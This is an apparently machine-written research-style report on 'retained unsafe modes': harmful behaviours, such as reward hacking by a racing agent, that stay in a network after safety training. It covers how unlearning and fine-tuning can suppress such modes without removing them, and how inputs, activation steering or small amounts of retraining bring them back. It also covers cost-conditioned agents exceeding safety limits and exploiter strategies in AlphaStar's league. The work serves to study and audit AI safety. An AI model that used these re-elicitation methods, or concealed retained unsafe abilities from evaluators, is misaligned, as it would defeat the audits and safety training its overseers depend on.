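# Retained unsafe modes in conditioned agents and how they are re-elicited

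## What is a retained unsafe mode, and what counts as bringing it back?

In AI safety research, a retained unsafe mode is a harmful behaviour that a neural network can still produce after its developers have trained it to behave otherwise. For example, a racing agent in a video game may have learned both to drive good laps and to circle a single checkpoint, which collects points faster than finishing the race. If its developers then train it until it only drives laps, the network may have lost the ability to circle, or it may still have the ability but not use it. Someone watching the races cannot tell which unless an odd input or a small amount of further training makes the agent circle again.

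### Policies, conditions and modes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a description of its situation, s, takes an action, a, and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The reward is the designers' attempt to specify what they want, and an agent that scores well without doing what they wanted, as the circling agent does, is reward hacking.

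Language models start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of material. Developers use it, often with reinforcement learning, to turn the pretrained network into an assistant, and they call this stage post-training. A game-playing agent can skip pretraining and start with random values for its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network.

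Many agents take an additional input, a condition z, that specifies what kind of behaviour to produce. The policy is then π(a | s, z), the probability of action a in situation s given condition z. The condition may be a place to reach, a total score to aim for, a code that stands for a strategy, or a written prompt. Changing z changes the behaviour without changing the weights. A mode is a distinct, repeatable pattern of behaviour that such a policy can produce, and an unsafe mode is one that the developers would not want in deployment. Unsafe modes can come from reward hacks or from training exploiters, which are agents meant to find and use the weaknesses of another agent or a whole population of agents.

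Developers can make a conditioned agent behave safely by fixing z at a value they trust. This doesn't change the weights, so the network would still behave as before under other values of z. Fine-tuning the agent towards safe behaviour does change the weights, but it may not change the ones that produce the exploit.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators call the racing agent's ability to circle the checkpoint a capability and its tendency to do so a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the contrast as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model a system's chance of success at a task as only rising with its capability, whereas either too much or too little of a propensity can lower that chance. For example, an agent choosing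 between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500 does badly if it is reckless or if it avoids all risk. The model therefore has a range of propensities within which success is likely. When the researchers pushed six families of language models towards a tendency or its opposite, they could measure the shift, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone.

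A conditioned agent's disposition towards a mode is the share of ordinary episodes, with ordinary situations and ordinary values of z, in which the mode appears. The agent has the ability if any input at all would produce the mode. Seeing the exploit once proves the ability. Ordinary testing samples only ordinary episodes, so ten thousand races without the exploit show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the disposition is at most about three in ten thousand, but they don't rule out the ability.

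### Never learned, removed or deselected

An agent that never circles the checkpoint may never have learned to do so. Or it may have learned this mode and lost it, which counts as removal if relearning the mode takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. Or later training may have deselected the mode, making it rare or absent under ordinary conditions while the network can still produce it. This report measures loss by comparing the training needed to restore the mode with the training a matched agent needs if it never learned the mode. Loss can be partial, as when an agent relearns the mode in half the usual time.

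Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, built a network small enough to show the difference directly. It compresses 16 features into four internal numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along one internal axis, so removing the axis would destroy both. Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop reconstructing B but keep reconstructing the other features. They then scored how well B's output separated inputs that contained B from inputs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When training left the encoder (the part that forms the four internal numbers) unchanged, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.504, and resetting one number, the bias on B's output, brought it back to 0.820. When training also changed the encoder, B's output was again suppressed, but the same reset gave a score of only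 0.501.

The recovery is partly built into the design, since a fixed encoder necessarily preserves B's signal. In the other case, the loss was not complete, because more flexible detectors still picked up traces of B. The experiment is useful mainly for showing that very different internal states are compatible with the absence of a signal at the output.

The same distinction appears in larger networks in research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates methods that target a model's parameters from methods that target its outputs, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can achieve. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that unlearning can reduce accuracy on the forgotten material to 0 per cent and still leave the model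 fully restorable. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few weight updates on a relevant task were enough to revive them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from what they would have been had the model learned 1949 instead. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the weights after unlearning, U(θ), carry no information about the answer, Y. To test existing methods, they split a set of facts in two, retrained the unlearned model on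 one part and tested it on the other. The facts were unrelated, so retraining on one part could not have taught the model the other. Accuracy still returned to at least 88 per cent of its earlier level for facts from pretraining, so most of that knowledge had remained in the weights.

Retention is harder to test for modes than for facts, though. An agent can't deduce a founding date, but one that drives well might rediscover the circling trick within a few games, even with no trace of it left in the weights. A fast return is therefore weak evidence on its own. Deeb and Roger similarly object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline as a test of unlearning. A matched agent that drives equally well but never learned the trick provides one. If the retrained agent finds the trick in 1,000 games and the matched agent needs 50,000, the old mode was probably still there. If both need 1,000,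 the comparison gives no reason to think the mode was retained.

### Three routes back, and the access each one needs

Re-elicitation means bringing back a deselected mode. It can happen through an input, steering of the network's internal activations, or a little further training.

The simplest way to bring a mode back is through an input. Someone changes z, or arranges a situation s that triggers the mode, without changing the network. This requires black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the freedom to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. In a game, even less access can be enough, because an opponent on the same track shapes the situations the agent meets even if the developer hides z from everyone outside the company.

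Steering changes a network's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes from its input, while the network runs. It leaves the weights unchanged. In a common version of the method, a researcher records the activations on inputs that go with the behaviour and on inputs that do not, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction, d. Adding a multiple of d to later activations, so that v becomes v + m·d, makes the behaviour more likely. In the auditors' scheme, grey-box access gives a limited view of internals such as activations, while white-box access exposes all of them. Steering requires changing the activations as well as reading them, so it needs either the weights or an interface built for the purpose.

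Further training changes the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as white-box access, although a developer can also run the training for an outsider without sharing the weights. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the outsider needs a training environment and a reward for using the exploit. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access. Those evaluators would miss a mode that only steering or retraining can bring back.

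All of these methods can also give a network a behaviour it never had. Enough training will teach almost anything, and a prompt that explains a trick step by step may supply the trick. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one. They point out that models with and without the latent capability can perform identically before training, but that a latent capability may surface with very little data and computation. They propose measuring, in bits, how much predictive information training adds to the model.

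A researcher can also use the matched agent as a control for inputs and steering, by giving it the same prompt or making the same change to its activations. If it starts circling too, the prompt or change has not brought back a retained mode.

### How a rare mode can become a common one

Suppose the racing agent behaves as a mixture, with weight 0.999 on a safe mode and 0.001 on an exploit mode. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe language models in this way, as a well-behaved component plus an ill-behaved one, and the arithmetic is Bayes' rule. If w is the weight of the exploit mode before an input x, its weight afterwards is

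w′ = w·P(x | exploit) / [w·P(x | exploit) + (1 − w)·P(x | safe)].

If the input is 1,000 times more likely under the exploit mode than otherwise, then w′ = (0.001 × 1,000) / (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999) = 1/1.999, or about one half. With this input, the mode appears in about half of races, up from one in a thousand.

In this model, a low starting weight on the exploit mode gives only weak protection, because each independent clue multiplies the mode's odds. Only a weight of exactly zero protects against every input. Three independent clues, each ten times more likely under the exploit mode, make up the factor of 1,000, and six raise the mode's weight to 0.999. If training had cut the starting weight to one in a million, six clues would still raise it to a half.

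On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and steering adds another term to the sum. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models the log-odds that a language model takes on a given persona as b + a·m + γN^(1−α). Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt; a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Each example adds a little less evidence than the one before, and steering shifts the starting point. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out averages of the model's behaviour, across five sets of questions on traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. A prompt and a steering strength that are each too weak to change the behaviour alone can therefore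 change it together.

The formula did not hold under very strong steering, and in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the steering method may have failed, or that some networks do not represent the concept, in which case no amount of steering would work. Steering would likewise fail to elicit a mode that an agent never learned.

A real network may not be a mixture of distinct modes. Any distribution can be divided mathematically into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part, but the results of Wolf and colleagues require the parts to be clearly distinct. They concede that there is no natural way to extract the true parts from a real model, and they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. An unsafe behavior may also have a small probability without belonging to any mode. Suppose circling takes ten wrong turns in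 a row. An agent with an exploit mode of weight 0.001 completes all ten once in a thousand races. A merely clumsy agent, which makes each wrong turn independently with probability 0.001, would complete them once in 10^30 attempts, and it has no circling strategy for an input to elicit.

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so a prompt has a definite likelihood under each component. A reinforcement learning policy assigns probabilities only to actions, so it gives no likelihood for a situation. One substitute is to compare how often the situation occurred in training alongside the exploit with how often it occurred alongside safe driving, but the trained policy may not respond in proportion. It might ignore the cue or switch over completely at the first sign of it. Which of these happens has to be tested, and may differ between agents.

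### The persona selection model

The question about game-playing agents comes from an idea about language models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, because predicting text well means predicting what real people, fictional characters and machines would write. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Their formal statement of this idea closely resembles the mixture calculation. Pretraining yields a distribution over personas, and each training example raises the weight of personas that would have given that response and lowers the weight of those that would not. The result is still a distribution, which the text of a conversation can shift again. Marks and colleagues do not claim that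 this explains everything an assistant does, and they allow that post-training can teach new abilities.

If post-training mostly selects among characters learned in pretraining, hostile characters may stay in a language model at a low weight, and a game-playing agent's exploits might stay in its network in the same way. This parallel needs support, because Marks and colleagues distinguish language models from the agents that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning from random weights, which had no pretraining to supply characters. Even for language models, they think the view that fine-tuning is simply conditioning goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the LessWrong comments on *The persona selection model*, a critic objected that most of its evidence could have counted in its favour however the experiments had come out. A co-author cited a model that was trained on archaic bird names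 and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. The critic granted that it would be harder to claim both this result and its opposite as support.

Conditioned agents allow a more direct test. Their developers choose the conditions, can keep a full record of what the agent practised, and can often afford to train a second agent that was never exposed to the exploit. For most large language models, pretraining is too expensive to make that last comparison.

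## How do goal-, return- and skill-conditioned agents hold safe and unsafe behaviour in one network?

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions less likely when they score badly. The methods that produce conditioned agents often instead train the network to reproduce a bad episode when given a condition that describes it. A driving agent trained this way may drive well when asked for a good lap and recklessly when asked for a reckless one, even if its developers never wanted reckless laps.

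### Goals and relabelled failures

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as its condition z, such as the spot on a table where a robot arm should leave a box. The simplest reward is −1 for each step when the box is not at that spot and 0 when it is. An untrained policy almost never moves the box there, so nearly all its attempts receive the same score and it learns nothing from them.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) got round this by relabelling failures. Suppose the arm aims for the left corner and the box ends up in the middle. The training program stores every step of the attempt with its original goal, "left corner". It then stores the same steps again with the goal changed to "middle" and recalculates the rewards, which turns the attempt into a success. This is valid because the goal affects only what the arm does, and the same pushes would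 have moved the box in the same way under any goal. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for another purpose.

In a toy puzzle where an agent flips one bit per move to match a target string, a standard algorithm managed strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. With relabelling, a simulated arm learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly, while the same algorithm failed at all three tasks without it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls relabelling ubiquitous for tasks that an agent either passes or fails.

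Relabelling doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the new goal. If the arm knocks a glass off the table, and the set of goals includes places on the floor, the attempt becomes a successful example of putting the glass on the floor. This follows from the rule Andrychowicz and colleagues used, but they didn't measure it because their tasks had no such hazards. Developers also have a reason to train on goals they don't need, because the arm learned faster when it practised many goals than when it practised one. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend this even if only one goal matters.

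Matthews and colleagues extend the idea to every goal at once. They use Craftax, a survival game, with 512 goals that range from collecting wood to reaching a deep dungeon level. Their network outputs estimates for all 512 goals at once, so each step of play updates all of them. This slowed training by only 34 per cent compared with learning about a single goal, whereas relabelling each step 512 times ran 264 times slower than their method. Because the estimates are rough, the researchers combine this network with an ordinary goal-conditioned one. When the agent reaches a hard goal by accident while pursuing another, the all-goals network learns roughly how to get there. That can be enough for the agent to reach the goal when someone later commands it, even if it had never succeeded when aiming for it. A log of the commands an agent has carried out is therefore an incomplete list of what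 it can do, and developers would also need to record everything it reached by accident.

A goal usually specifies an end state but not how to reach it. If the arm can put the box in the corner either by going round a person's hand or by hitting the hand, both routes satisfy the same goal, and no value of z selects the harmful one. Separating the two routes requires a condition that describes the whole episode.

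### Imitating a requested score and safety cost

A decision transformer, a design from 2021, conditions on the total reward of an episode. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. For each step of a recording, the training program adds up the rewards from that step to the end, a total called the return-to-go. The network learns to predict the recorded agent's next action from the recent returns-to-go, situations and actions. Future rewards are unknown when the agent is running, so the user's target replaces the recorded total, as *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) explains. The program then subtracts each reward from the target as the agent earns it.

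A return-conditioned network can learn from bad laps as well as good ones. If a bad lap scored 20 points, the network learns what driving leads to that score. But there are many ways to drive badly, so a request for 20 points may produce a mix of different mistakes rather than a distinct mode.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) added a second target, for safety cost, in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulated robot tasks, cost counts violations such as crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. A user might ask for a return of 80 and a cost of 10, meaning 80 points with at most 10 violations.

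An invented dataset illustrates the effect of the cost target. It contains ten recorded laps. In each, the driver reaches the same fork and can either stay on the track or cut across a spectator area.

| Number of laps | Action at the fork | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stay on the track | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | Stay on the track | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | Stay on the track, then scrape the barriers | 80 | 10 |
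| 3 | Cut across | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | Cut across | 95 | 20 |

If the user asks for a return of 80 and a cost of 0, three laps in the data match, and the driver stayed on the track in all of them. An agent that has fitted the data perfectly also stays on the track. If the user keeps the return at 80 but changes the cost to 10, four laps match, and the driver cut across in three of them. The same agent, with the same weights, now cuts across three times in four.

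The user may have meant 10 as an upper limit. Staying on the track would have respected that limit and earned the same 80 points, but the agent imitates laps that actually cost 10. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a basic weakness of the approach: training to match a cost treats it as a quantity to hit, when the designers wanted a ceiling. They write the ideal policy as

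π(a | s, z) = π_data(a | s) · P(z | s, a) / P(z | s),

where π_data(a | s) is how often action a appears in the data in situation s, and P(z | s, a) is how often the episode then achieves the requested return and cost. In the example, 4 of the 10 laps cut across, 3 of those 4 match the request, and 4 of all 10 laps match it, which gives 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.75. This is Bayes' rule again, as in the mixture calculation for language models. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly treat prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of supplying a condition to a single predictor.

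The formula also shows why asking for success may leave a lot of unwanted behaviour in place. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses agents that imitate the successful episodes in a dataset. Each action keeps its original probability, multiplied by its success rate relative to the average. If reckless overtaking makes up 10 per cent of the data and succeeds 90 per cent as often as the average action, it still makes up 9 per cent of what the agent does. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and that when the method fails, it does so by barely changing the policy. However, the guarantee covers only success as the dataset defines it. If laps through the spectator area count as successes more often than average, imitating successes makes them more common.

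Liu and colleagues needed unsafe recordings to train a network that could respond to many cost targets. They ran a conventional safe-learning algorithm while gradually raising its cost limit, recorded every episode, and then thinned out the duplicates so that the data covered a wide range of returns and costs. They tested several agents on five robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. A decision transformer with a cost target and no other changes had an average cost of 4.42 times the limit. Their full method, the constrained decision transformer, averaged 0.72 times the limit, and its actual cost rose and fell with the cost the user requested.

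They also trained an agent to imitate only the safe episodes. It reached only 0.39 times the limit, but its reward averaged 71 on a scale where 100 matches the best recorded episode, compared with 83 for the constrained decision transformer. On one task, in which a drone must fly fast between two boundaries, it scored 33 and the constrained decision transformer scored 64. This agent resembles the control proposed earlier, an agent that never learned the unsafe mode, except that it performs worse. The two methods differ in more than their data, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing unsafe episodes. Still, the gap suggests why developers might keep such episodes even when they want only safe behaviour.

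### How closely behaviour follows the command

The racing example assumes a perfect fit and a predictable world. Bai and colleagues studied what happens when the world is slightly unpredictable. They proved that, on average, the return falls short of the target by at most a constant times

ε(1/α + 2)H².

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the largest chance, at any step, that the world departs from its predictable course. The coverage, α, is the smallest share, across starting situations, of recorded episodes that match the requested return and cost exactly. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any policy, and targets that fall at each step by exactly the reward received and the cost incurred.

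This formula depends heavily on coverage. With 10 steps and ε = 0.0001, it gives 0.12 if one episode in ten matches the request, and about 10 if one in a thousand does. Safe, high-scoring episodes are often scarce, so the agent can be least reliable when asked for a high return and a low cost.

Rarity protects against unsafe requests less than this might suggest. If the world is fully predictable, ε is zero and so is the whole expression, however small α is. With unlimited data, a mode that appeared in one lap in a million would then be as available as any other. A network trained on a finite dataset would probably fit such a lap poorly, but developers cannot count on this.

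The theorem's cost inequality limits only how far the agent's cost can fall below its target, so an agent whose cost far exceeds the target satisfies it automatically. Bai and colleagues nevertheless present the theorem as keeping both return and cost near their targets.

Luck in the dataset is one reason an agent might exceed the cost the user asked for. Suppose cutting across the spectator area has a cost of 0 half the time, because nobody is there, and 10 otherwise. The dataset holds three laps on the track and six across the spectator area, three of them lucky, and all nine score 80. If the user asks for a return of 80 and a cost of 0, six laps match, the three on the track and the three lucky ones. The agent therefore cuts across half the time and averages a cost of 2.5. It can imitate the lucky drivers' actions but can't reproduce their luck, a point Russo makes about successful episodes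 in general.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the cost targets given to trained constrained decision transformers with the costs the agents actually incurred. One agent exceeded its targets, another stayed further below them than necessary, and a third exceeded some and fell below others. They also tested agents on nine robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, following the usual practice of setting the cost target to the limit and the return target to the highest return in the data. The agents stayed within the limit on seven tasks, but incurred 2.23 times the limit on a task in which a four-legged robot runs in circles and 1.12 times on a similar task with a drone. Liu and colleagues had measured 0.88 times the limit on the drone task when the limit was 10, so a good result at one setting doesn't show how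 the agent will behave at another.

Wachi and colleagues then showed that better commands could fix much of the problem. Under assumptions similar to those of Bai and colleagues, they proved that the gap between target and result consists mainly of a small bias and a random error. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data. It also varies smoothly with the target, so a test at one target gives information about nearby ones. Their method leaves the trained weights unchanged. It starts from a pair of targets known to be safe and tries new ones only where the estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, stays below the limit. With the new targets, cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. For the four-legged robot, changing only the targets cut the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward dropped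 from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is the best in the data.

### Commands that match nothing in the data

A user might ask the racing agent for a return of 95 and a cost of 0. No recorded lap has both, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises. The only lap with a return of 95 cut across the spectator area, and every lap with a cost of 0 stayed on the track.

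Liu and colleagues dealt with such conflicts by relabelling. For an impossible request, their program finds the best recorded episode within the cost target, copies it, and raises the copy's return label to the requested value. In the example, a copy of an 80-point lap would be labelled "return 95, cost 0", so the agent would learn to respond to the impossible request by driving safely. When they left out relabelling, held the cost target fixed and raised the return target, the actual cost rose past the limit. With relabelling, the agent stayed safe. Someone who controlled only the return target could therefore push an agent trained without relabelling into unsafe behaviour.

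*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that return-conditioned agents become unreliable when the target return is outside the range recorded in their data, and that the best target varies. For a simulated walking robot, the best target was 0.8 times the highest recorded return in one dataset and 1.0 times in two others. A developer could cap requests at the highest recorded return, but this stops the agent from doing better than its data.

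The same holds for cost. Liu and colleagues asked two kinds of agent for costs above the highest in the dataset. The constrained decision transformer levelled off. With a simpler imitator that took the cost limit as an extra input, the actual cost rose sharply on one task and the reward fell sharply on the others. Agents can also go beyond their data without such a request. On the task where a car has to drive fast between two boundaries, the decision transformer with only a cost target added beat the best recorded return, at nearly 12 times the cost limit.

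Some generalisation is predictable. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that relabelling lets an agent learn to reach goals it never met in training, because it has practised reaching others nearby. So even if every training episode in which the glass ends up on one part of the floor is removed, the agent might still be able to put it there.

### Skills discovered without a task

A developer can read the meaning of a goal, return or cost. In skill discovery, the agent is conditioned on a code, z, whose meaning emerges during training. This differs from the strategy codes of some StarCraft agents, which describe how people played. The training program uses no task reward. It draws a random z, lets the agent act, and rewards it for behaving differently than it does under other codes.

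One way to express this is to maximise the mutual information between the states that the agent visits, S, and the code, Z, which Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, write as

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

H measures variety. The agent does well if it visits many different states overall but only a narrow range under any one code, so an observer could work out the code from the states it visits.

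A newer family of methods rewards movement directly. A second network, φ, turns each state into a point in the same space as the codes, and the agent's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

With two-dimensional codes, z = (1, 0) might come to mean "go east" and z = (−1, 0) "go west". A limit on how far apart φ can place two states keeps φ from inflating the reward. The formula has no term for danger, so a step east through a fire gets the same reward as an equally long step east across an empty floor.

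Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, compared skill-discovery methods in a simulated circular room with four hazardous areas. They sampled 2,000 skills from each method across five training runs. The skills from the movement-based method covered the whole room and went straight through the hazards. The researchers then trained a controller to reach random destinations by choosing among the skills, without telling it where the hazards were. It reached 99.5 per cent of its destinations with the movement-based skills, at an average safety cost of 12.0, and 98.5 per cent with skills also trained on human preferences, at a safety cost of 6.7. A system that builds on hazardous skills can therefore behave hazardously too.

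The evidence is less clear for more complicated robots. With a simulated car, a four-legged robot and an ant-like robot, the movement-based method failed to learn useful skills, and the robots moved little and incurred little cost. The cost was low because the robots lacked ability, so this result shows little about what a more capable agent would learn. The 2026 paper states more generally that unconstrained skill discovery can produce unsafe, unethical or misaligned behaviour. In its method, people label behaviours as relevant or irrelevant during training, while other methods impose safety constraints in advance.

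Human-Aligned Skill Discovery adds a second reward, which it learns from comparisons. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a network learns to give higher scores to the kind that people pick. The total reward is

r = r_skill + α · r_preference,

where α sets how much the preferences count. In most of the experiments, a formula took the place of the person. In the circular room, it gave credit for moving and for getting far from the start, and subtracted a point for each step in a hazardous area. Applying preferences to the whole path mattered: an earlier method that used them to choose destinations reached some of those destinations in undesirable ways.

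If α is negative, the penalty for entering a hazard becomes a bonus. Hussonnois and colleagues report in an appendix to the 2025 paper that a negative α can produce skills contrary to human values, though they give no measurements, and they advise developers to keep it positive. The result means that a learned model of human preferences can also be used to train an agent against those preferences. It doesn't show that an agent trained with a positive α holds hostile skills, because α is a training setting in this version of the method and reversing it requires training the agent again.

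In another version, the user sets α at run time, so the policy becomes π(a | s, z, α). During training, α took the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the skills resemble those of an agent that learned no preferences, and they cross the hazards. At higher values, they avoid the hazards but cover less of the room. This one network therefore holds both safe and unsafe behaviour, and α selects between them. The network handled values between those used in training but failed outside their range, so setting a negative α is not a dependable way to get hostile skills from it.

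### The objection that this is only a matter of access

One view is that a reckless mode behind a documented control is not a hidden danger, because a user who asks for a cost of 20 and gets a reckless lap has received what they asked for. The developer can also fix the control's value, limit its range or keep it away from users.

This is mostly right for a well-tested cost target. These experiments show that a network can hold safe and unsafe modes together, but not that an unsafe mode survives later safety training, because none of them trained a finished agent to behave safely under every command and then tested for the old behaviour.

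Restricting access to commands works only if the developer knows which ones are unsafe and the rest produce safe behaviour. Wachi and colleagues found an agent that reached more than twice its limit under the standard safe setting. Liu and colleagues found that, without their relabelling step, raising the score target made the agent break its safety limit even though the limit had not changed. An opponent may also be able to push a return-conditioned agent away from its target without access to its commands.

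Skill codes are even harder to restrict because nobody has labelled them. A developer can run 2,000 skills in a small simulated room and see which ones cross a hazard, but for a robot with many joints in a varied environment, a sample of that size could easily miss the dangerous codes. Restricting z also gives no protection once someone else has the weights.

Known controls are useful for research, however. Before safety training, a developer can request a reckless lap and confirm that the agent can drive one. After training, the developer can repeat the request, but a safe lap could mean either that training removed the reckless behaviour or that the agent retains it and no longer selects it for that request.

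## Do agents trained in populations keep the strategies of exploiters?

An agent that learns a competitive game by playing against copies of itself can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if one version favours rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and training eventually returns to rock. Every version beats the one before it, but none is harder to beat overall. Developers often deal with this by training a population of agents that includes exploiters. An exploiter only has to find a way to beat particular opponents, not play well in general. Those opponents can then practise against it until they no longer have the weakness it found.

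Population training therefore deliberately produces many exploitative strategies. The finished agent may keep some of them, depending partly on whether the exploiters had their own networks.

### How AlphaStar's league worked

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, plays StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player picks one of three "races" with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes its training.

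Training began by teaching a network to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. From each recording, the researchers extracted a strategy code, z, which recorded the first 20 units and buildings the player made and what else appeared during the game. They conditioned the network on z but blanked it a tenth of the time so that the network also learned to play without it. After imitation alone, the network outranked 84 per cent of human players and could build every unit in the game.

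Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agents for winning. This alone would have narrowed their range of strategies, because an agent that has mastered ground units does worse at first when it tries aircraft. Vinyals and colleagues preserved variety in two ways. They penalised the agents for moving away from the imitating network, as measured by the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of action probabilities, p and q, are the same and grows as they differ more. They also drew codes at random from human games and gave the main agents a bonus for following them. Both methods work against deselection, in which a losing strategy would normally fade out. The penalty keeps the agent closer to what people did, and the bonus rewards it for strategies it might not choose itself.

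The league trained 12 agents at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them as opponents. Over 44 days it saved almost 900 of these copies.

| Role | Number | Opponents | After saving a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all saved players | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or older copies of them if it is losing badly | Restarts from the imitating network |
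| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | Restarts from the imitating network a quarter of the time |

Main agents played at least half their games against saved players and met the difficult ones more often. That share rose to 65 per cent when the league held strong main exploiters or past main agents that the current main agents could no longer beat. A saved player's weight in the draw was (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's win rate against it and p sets how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01. An exploiter that always loses drops out of the draw, but it returns if the main agent starts losing to it.

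This schedule maintains the main agent's defences but doesn't teach it to carry out an exploiter's strategy, except where that strategy resembles one of the human codes.

### What AlphaStar's main agents forgot and kept

Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. They took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training. This average was 46 per cent for agents trained only by self-play, against their current selves, and about 70 per cent for agents that played past versions, with or without self-play. The agents trained only by self-play still had high ratings, so an agent can become strong while losing to opponents it used to beat. In a separate comparison, adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

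When an agent loses to an old opponent, the loss doesn't show whether its network has forgotten the winning reply or only stopped using it. The researchers did not retrain these agents to see how quickly the reply came back. The same ambiguity arises in research on fine-tuning.

In the public test, the researchers ran the three main agents on the game's online server with no strategy code, and all three ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes the method as representing many strategies in a single network for each race. The online results show only how these networks played without a code. The main agents kept practising the coded strategies throughout the league, so those strategies had not been through anything like safety training.

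A code can also specify an underhand strategy, such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built beside the enemy's base. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on 17 hand-picked strategies, including this one, to use as test opponents. But each of these agents trained on one fixed code, so they aren't evidence that the final main agents could have carried out a cannon rush on request.

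Each exploiter had its own network, and its weights were never copied into a main agent, so a developer who deploys only the main agent does not deploy any exploiter's weights. The exploiters' strategies also seem to have differed from the main agents'. The league contained around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

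The main agent may still have some of what it needs to play the exploiters' strategies. It started from the same imitation of human play as the exploiters, and it had to learn to answer their attacks. But an agent can answer an attack without being able to carry it out, and perhaps without representing it clearly. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, trained their own version of AlphaStar and plotted its memory states during games against four opponents. The states did not visibly separate by opponent. A two-dimensional plot can hide structure, so this is only weak evidence that the network failed to tell the opponents apart.

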